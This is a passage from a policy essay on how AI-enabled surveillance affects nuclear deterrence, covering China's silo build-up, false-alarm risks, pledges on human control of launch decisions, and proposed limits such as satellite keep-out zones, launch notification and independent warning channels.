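Chinese writers usually treat surveillance as one part of a larger threat. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told The New York Times that China must consider whether the United States could use AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence together to weaken China's retaliation. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) describes a 2025 Chinese study with the same combination, in which AI helps locate launch sites on land and at sea, accurate conventional or nuclear weapons destroy them, and better warning data help interceptors stop the remaining missiles.

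A dispute over an American radar in South Korea shows how hard it can be to defend against one country's missiles without alarming another country. The United States deployed the radar with interceptors meant for North Korean missiles. China objected partly because the radar might also collect information about Chinese missile tests.

The timing of China's nuclear buildup suggests that AI was not the original cause. Xi began enlarging the arsenal about ten years ago, and construction of the silo fields had begun by March 2020, before the recent surge in AI. Chinese specialists were already worried about American precision weapons, although the Tsinghua report shows that some were also worried about AI by 2018.

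Kristensen and colleagues doubt that any single issue explains the silos. They list several likely motives, including surviving a first strike, overcoming missile defences, balancing mobile missiles with silos, responding to improvements in the American, Russian and Indian arsenals, and raising China's status and prestige. The first motive covers concerns about surveillance, but also about the accuracy of American warheads. Zhao (2024), a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy, distinguishes between technical and political reasons for the build-up. Better camouflage might ease technical worries, but it would not satisfy a government that wants a large arsenal as a mark of great-power status.

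Beijing's official explanation blames other countries. The white paper, quoted in Bloomberg's *China Warns of Nuclear Conflict Risks After Trump Orders Testing* (2025), complains that "certain countries" keep "massive nuclear arsenals" and continue to improve their ability to fight with them. Missile defence has become a bigger issue since Trump announced the Golden Dome project in 2025. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) describes the project as threatening to start a new arms race.

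The public evidence doesn't show how much of the build-up is due to surveillance. It is most consistent with the view that fear for the arsenal's survival is a major motive, that surveillance is one part of that fear, and that AI is a newer reason to continue a build-up that was already under way.

### Chinese warnings about relying on AI

Chinese researchers also worry that AI could harm China's own decisions. Two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that it could amplify false information and disrupt decisions along the whole chain of command, according to Clubic. Other specialists cited by the Jamestown Foundation say there is too little good data to train nuclear warning software. They add that an enemy who knew how a model weighted evidence could lead it to the wrong conclusion by showing some activities and hiding others.

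A former head of a Chinese research centre on internet governance wrote in a Communist Party journal in 2025 that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could make leaders doubt those systems in an emergency. Yuan describes a related concern that rival governments cannot predict each other's actions if they cannot work out how each other's AI reaches conclusions.

These warnings conflict with the demands of launch on warning, and some of the same Chinese literature recommends AI for sorting the warning data. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told The New York Times that nobody was handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI would now influence all the information those decisions depend on.

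### Russia, India and the United States

The best-documented Russian response to detection is the Soviet navy's move to protected seas during the Cold War. The link between detection and Russia's recent weapons is less direct. CSIS thinks Russia developed the Avangard glide vehicle and the Kinzhal and Tsirkon missiles, which can evade American warning and defence systems, mainly because it feared American missile defence and surveillance. In 2018 Vladimir Putin gave a narrower reason, the American withdrawal from a treaty limiting missile defences. Russia has also put more emphasis on jamming and deception. Its submarines were making more patrols by 2017, but escaping American sensors is only one possible reason.

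No comparable link is documented for India. In 2003 the Indian government announced it had approved alternative chains of command for nuclear retaliation, which protects against the loss of its leaders but does not hide any weapons. Saalman found that official Indian publications on military AI mostly discuss borders, terrorism and conventional war. A 2022 report from the defence production department covers surveillance, drones and autonomous weapons but does not use the word "nuclear". Retired officers and academics do discuss the risks, and Indian planners may also be concerned despite the official silence.

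The United States has changed its sensors mainly because it fears missing an attack. General Glen VanHerck, then commander of NORAD, told Congress in April 2021 that rivals had invested in weapons that could strike with little or no warning and in aircraft and ships designed to evade existing sensors. The old radar chain across the Arctic was also wearing out, and glide vehicles might fly around it. In July 2021, VanHerck's command ran one of its experiments combining a worldwide sensor network with AI and cloud computing.

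The United States also has some reason to worry about its submarines being found. Yuan cites a study reporting that China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space and hopes eventually to track American submarines worldwide. There is no public evidence that the US Navy has changed its missile submarine patrols as a result.

Bombers are easier to find. In 2025, after 18 months of planning, Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia in cargo trucks and used them to hit about 40 aircraft. By some estimates, the attack damaged or destroyed up to 70% of Russia's operational strategic bombers. CSIS responded by recommending better protection for American bombers, which would not threaten China's ability to retaliate.

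### Do these responses make nuclear war more likely?

China's attempt to protect its arsenal looks threatening from Washington. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton as saying in March 2025 that China had more intercontinental missile launchers than the United States and would at least triple its stockpile by 2035. In October 2025, Trump said China would equal the United States in nuclear weapons in five years. But the highest official forecast for 2035 is 1,500 Chinese warheads, about 40% of the current American stockpile of 3,700.

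American forecasts of China's arsenal have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 2020 the Pentagon still put the number in the low 200s. Washington can overestimate Chinese weapons and Beijing can overestimate American sensors, so each may build forces against a threat that is partly imaginary.

The new silos also complicate American planning, because an attack on them would use up hundreds of warheads that the United States needs to deter Russia. In The Telegraph's *The secret tests that expose China’s race for nuclear superiority* (2026), Darya Dolzikova of the British think tank RUSI warns of doubts about whether American forces can deter attacks in two regions at once. If the United States deployed more warheads to compensate, Chinese planners would have new evidence that their silos were in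 danger.

Higher alert adds a risk of accident. If each country that relies on launch on warning had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of launching because of a false alarm, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in 50 years would be about 10% with two such countries and about 14% with three.

A conventional war could create other false alarms. China has about 300 launchers for the DF-26, a missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and an enemy might not know which kind an incoming missile carried. Some Chinese experts have suggested attacking American warning satellites during a conventional war to make China's regional missiles more effective. The United States might take that as the start of a nuclear attack.

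There is also a good argument that China's response could make war less likely. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger and more capable arsenal could make Chinese leaders less anxious about its survival and less likely to overreact. The United States and Russia have long kept missiles in silos and warning satellites, and both insist they are stabilising. China could reasonably want the same protection.

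A first strike is also less attractive when more of the enemy's weapons would survive it. In the earlier example, a leader expected five enemy warheads to land after striking first, and 100 if the enemy attacked first. That leader would strike if the chance of an enemy attack seemed higher than 5%. If 50 warheads would land even after a first strike, the threshold would rise to 50%.

The benefit depends on how the weapons survive. A launcher in a deep tunnel or a quiet submarine lets leaders wait for better information, while a silo missile that can survive only if it is launched early puts them under pressure to launch. Kristensen and colleagues think China's tunnels already make it impossible for an enemy to prevent all retaliation, and that a nuclear attack would probably follow a crisis, giving China time to arm its missiles. If they are right, China can keep its warheads in storage and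 still be able to retaliate. CSIS finds that very few mobile missiles would survive a surprise attack in peacetime. If Chinese leaders think the CSIS estimate is closer to the truth, they have a strong reason to arm the silo missiles and rely on warning. They may also be less willing to accept limits on their arsenal, as both CSIS and The New York Times suggest.

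## What limits on surveillance and AI could reduce the danger?

Governments could limit the sensors and software that make them fear their nuclear forces will be found, or make their own warning systems harder to mislead. These are alternatives to building more missiles, which is expensive. So far, governments have mostly made promises about who decides to launch.

### What have governments promised?

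The Biden administration promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of US nuclear policy, to keep humans involved in every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who suggested such a pledge while working at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea odd and had bigger worries at the time. Britain and France made similar pledges later in 2022. But Jack Shanahan, the retired general, points out in an Arms Control Association article that the three countries' joint paper to the United Nations did not mention AI. American diplomats drafted a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons for an international declaration on military AI, then dropped it from the final version.

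On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House wording quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary made the same point, a first for China, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear decisions...* (2024). Pranay Vaddi, a White House arms control official under Biden, considers the matching sentences in the two summaries a success but would not call them an agreement.

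Both governments' positions have since become less clear. Saalman notes that China's November 2025 white paper returned to older, vaguer wording about human control over "relevant weapon systems", which doesn't single out nuclear weapons. The Trump administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025, so it is uncertain whether the 2022 pledge still stands.

American law is weaker than the 2022 policy. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's order. The section, *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence to support strategic deterrence*, provides for no penalties or inspections, and in it Congress also welcomes AI in early-warning networks.

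A firmer rule is pending in a draft act that a Senate committee approved in June. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee did not adopt the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier. Congress was still working on the act in November, Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported.

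In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a legally non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence...* (2025), which demanded human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system and urged nuclear states to publish policies saying how they would ensure this. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China abstained, since Mennesson and Harjani's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapon state either abstained or opposed the text.

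Britain and France voted against a resolution that quotes their own pledge approvingly, so their objection is unlikely to have been to human control itself. The United States objected to a broader resolution on military AI because it might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The divide persisted in December 2026, when 75 countries at a review conference for the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for full human control and warned about AI in nuclear command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

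### What did Trump and Xi agree?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a looser account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which describes a proposal from Xi to Trump rather than an agreement. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

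Bessent also said the leaders discussed nuclear weapons (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), but he did not connect that discussion to the one about AI. The understanding is broader than the 2024 statement because it includes conventional operations, but it is less exact. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major.

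### What the promises leave out

The table compares what each commitment covers. Warning and assessment come before the launch decision, and so does most targeting.

| Commitment | Launch decision | Warning and assessment | Nuclear targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | Human involvement | Covered if critical to informing the president | Covered on the same condition |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Human control | Not covered | Not covered |
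| US law, fiscal year 2025 | Human action required | AI welcomed, with care | Not covered |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Human control and oversight | Covered as part of the command system | Not mentioned |
| US Senate draft, 2026 | AI prohibited | No specific nuclear rule | Proposed ban left out |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Human involvement, if the action is "major" | Unclear | Unclear |

A president could comply with every entry in the second column while software detected the attack, estimated its size and ranked the possible replies. The president would still make the decision but might have no independent evidence to base it on. Only the 2022 policy and the UN resolution clearly cover these earlier stages, and the word "critical" is open to interpretation. An official could reasonably say that a program that sorts satellite images isn't critical, even if it discarded an important image.

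Shanahan adds that much of the relevant software is outside the nuclear command system. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and many ordinary intelligence networks feed or could feed into them. A rule that applied only to equipment labelled as nuclear would miss a language model that summarised intelligence for a conventional war, even if its summary later reached the president.

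Banning AI from nuclear command entirely would close the gap, but McGuire calls this "profoundly wrong" because it would also give up AI's benefits for early warning. The pledges are still worth having. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks that China's 2024 commitment was a valuable first step, but that much work remained.

### Keep-out zones around warning satellites

In a 2021 report for the Carnegie Endowment, James Acton, Thomas MacDonald and Pranay Vaddi proposed keep-out zones around satellites in high orbits, where the main warning satellites are. Each country would promise not to bring its spacecraft within an agreed distance of another's. A country would then be less likely to mistake a malfunction or an inspection close to its warning satellites for the start of a nuclear attack.

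The zone mainly gives a satellite's owner time to react. A satellite orbiting 100 km below geosynchronous height gains about 940 km a day on the satellites above it, so it would take about 13 hours to drift across a zone 500 km wide (a distance chosen for illustration). If it used its engine to approach at 100 metres a second, it would take about 80 minutes. Either would be long enough for the owner to telephone or move the satellite.

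Compliance with a keep-out zone is fairly easy to check because telescopes and radars on the ground already track objects at that height. The rule would disadvantage countries that inspect or eavesdrop on foreign satellites from nearby. China would also give up part of an option that some of its experts have recommended, but only part, because the zone would not prevent jamming, hacking or a missile fired from the ground.

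The rule would not work for the large tracking constellations now going into low orbit. Satellites there can approach each other at up to 15 km a second and would cross the same zone in about half a minute, often by accident.

### Launch notification

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. A wider agreement could add China and also cover hypersonic gliders and space rockets. It would forbid only unannounced launches, and infrared satellites would detect most violations within minutes. It would mainly disadvantage governments that want to keep their test schedules secret.

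Launch notification can help prevent only the false alarms that begin with an actual rocket. Of the four described earlier, only the one in 1995 did. Norway had announced that launch, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. Notices therefore need to reach the people watching the screens, and software that automatically compares each new track with the announced launches would help. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging warning data, but they never opened it.

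Advance notice of a launch makes an innocent explanation more likely, but crews should still check that the flight path matches the notice before dismissing the track. An attacker could announce a radar-blinding missile, like the one the Russians feared in 1995, as a test.

### Protected patrol areas for submarines

A sanctuary agreement would keep foreign attack submarines, drones and listening equipment out of waters where a country's missile submarines patrol. Russia and China would gain most from this, while the United States would lose most because its own missile submarines are already safe in the open ocean and it would have to stop following other countries' submarines near their bases. Any Chinese sanctuary in the South China Sea would also cover waters that several neighbours claim.

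Verification is the larger problem. To confirm that no quiet American submarine was inside the area covered by the agreement, China would have to be able to detect one reliably, and if it could, it would have much less need of the agreement. The US Navy could show that it was complying by revealing where its submarines were, but it won't do that.

A sanctuary could even help a hunter that later broke the agreement, because the hunter would have a smaller area to search. In Stefanick's example, ten attack submarines need about 180 days to search a bastion thoroughly, but they would need only about 18 if the missile submarines stayed inside a sanctuary a tenth of that size. A sanctuary therefore has to be large, but other navies will object more to a larger one.

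### Could countries limit the tracking of nuclear forces?

The most direct remedy would be to forbid continuous tracking of mobile launchers. Treaty monitoring can use much older images than targeting can, which helps answer the common objection that the same satellites monitor arms control agreements. An analyst counting launchers at a garrison can usually work with a week-old image, while an attacker needs a position less than about half an hour old. In principle, delaying all images of missile areas by 24 hours would leave most treaty monitoring intact and make the images nearly useless for aiming, because a launcher driving at 40 km/h could be 960 km away by then.

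The need for surveillance in conventional war is a much harder objection to answer. In a war over Taiwan, American commanders would want to find the launchers of China's DF-26 missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, within minutes. China wants similar coverage of American ships. Limits would require both militaries to give up surveillance they value every day in return for protection against a disarming strike that may never come.

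The delay would also exist only in software, so a country could remove it in seconds at the start of a crisis. Inspectors could not be sure beforehand that the program running was the one they had been shown. A limit on the number of radar satellites would be easier to check, since other countries can count satellites and record their radar pulses. But it would have to include commercial satellites, whose owners sell images to governments, and it would not limit how much information software extracts from each image.

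### Separate sensors for nuclear and conventional missions

If one satellite both warns of nuclear attack and helps intercept conventional missiles, an enemy has a military reason to disable it in a conventional war. If separate satellites did the two jobs, the enemy could attack the conventional ones and leave the nuclear warning ones alone. Nobody would have to give up a capability, but the owner would pay for much of the equipment twice.

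Separating nuclear from conventional satellites would work only if the other side believed the labels. It can see a satellite's orbit and perhaps its antennas, but not who receives the data. The owner would also be tempted to use the nuclear satellites for conventional targeting once the others had failed. Separation is even harder on the ground because of the number of networks Shanahan describes. Saalman notes that the United States asks for human control of nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over conventional force, so it is unclear which standard applies to equipment that serves both.

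### What can a country do alone?

A government can make its own warning system safer without a treaty or inspectors. The most useful rule is to keep the satellite and radar channels independent until people compare their outputs, because a second sensor quickly loses its value as shared errors increase. Engineers can test this independence by feeding a false launch into the satellite channel and checking that the radar program's output doesn't change. The two channels should also have different training data and preferably different developers. The drawback is that a combined model might detect a faint attack sooner. A government could still use such a model to alert people, but require the separate channels to agree before anyone considered launching.

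Tests should include the kinds of data that have caused false alarms, such as the 1979 exercise data, the erroneous twos produced by a faulty chip, sunlight reflected off high cloud, and a research rocket with a flight path like a Trident missile's. Shanahan wants teams to deliberately attack the software, but warns that no simulation can reproduce the entire command system in a crisis. The Senate draft would require tests of military AI against "adaptive adversaries" and a central record of failures and near misses. If those rules applied to warning software, they would require the kind of error log that NORAD lacked before June 1980. However, the Pentagon proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would oversee the tests.

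Operators also need to see how uncertain the software is. A useful display would give the age of each image, show which sensors had detected the object independently, and allow the answer "unknown". If the software rates 100 tracks as 90% likely to be missiles, about 90 should turn out to be missiles, and staff can check this against the rockets that countries launch every year. They have no real attacks to check a percentage for "this is a nuclear attack" against, so the display should show that judgement separately from whether the object is a missile.

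A posture that does not require a decision within minutes would reduce the risk most. If a government decides to wait for nuclear explosions before it retaliates, a false alarm alone cannot lead to a launch, even if the warning software is very bad. By waiting, the United States would risk losing 400 silo missiles. These carry one warhead each, less than a quarter of the 1,770 deployed warheads that Asia Financial reports, and the submarines at sea would survive. The choice is harder for China because most of its new long-range launchers are silos, but it can make waiting safer by moving more of its mobile launchers into the field in a crisis.

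A rival cannot verify an order to wait, though it can see some of the supporting arrangements, such as warheads in storage. The order lowers the risk of an accidental war whether or not the rival believes it exists.

### Objections from strategists who want counterforce

Some strategists would reject limits on tracking even if inspectors could verify them. They favour damage limitation, partly because a US promise to defend Seoul or Tokyo is more believable if keeping it would not mean the destruction of American cities. Rand argues that these strategists and their opponents can read the same sensor data and reach opposite conclusions. A slightly better magnetometer changes almost nothing for someone who thinks a few surviving weapons are enough to deter, but someone who wants to limit damage sees every small improvement as an opportunity and, in enemy hands, a threat. Rand cites a 2023 congressional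 commission on US nuclear strategy that treated technological change as a reason for faster innovation and a larger force.

Rand thinks the gradual progress of quantum sensors will leave mutual vulnerability in place, and sees this as a reason to take restraint more seriously. How much verification an agreement needs depends partly on how much tracking improves. A country that cheated would gain little if better tracking saved very few cities, so its rival could tolerate some doubt. But if tracking came close to making a disarming strike possible, cheating would bring a large advantage, and it would be dangerous to rely on an agreement that nobody could check.

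Supporters of counterforce can accept several of the other measures without weakening their strategy much, because launch notices, keep-out zones in high orbit and better-tested warning software don't protect Chinese launchers. These measures lower the chance of a mistaken Chinese launch, which would harm the United States whatever its strategy.

That shared interest also weakens the objection that nobody can inspect software, because the United States has little reason to fear thorough testing of China's warning programs, even if it is done in secret. Saalman suggests starting talks with particular uses of AI, such as decision support in radars, because technical and industry reports describe these more fully than official doctrine does. The two countries could exchange examples of sunlight reflections and research rockets that had fooled their sensors, after removing details that revealed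 how sensitive the sensors were. Each could then test its own software on the other's examples.
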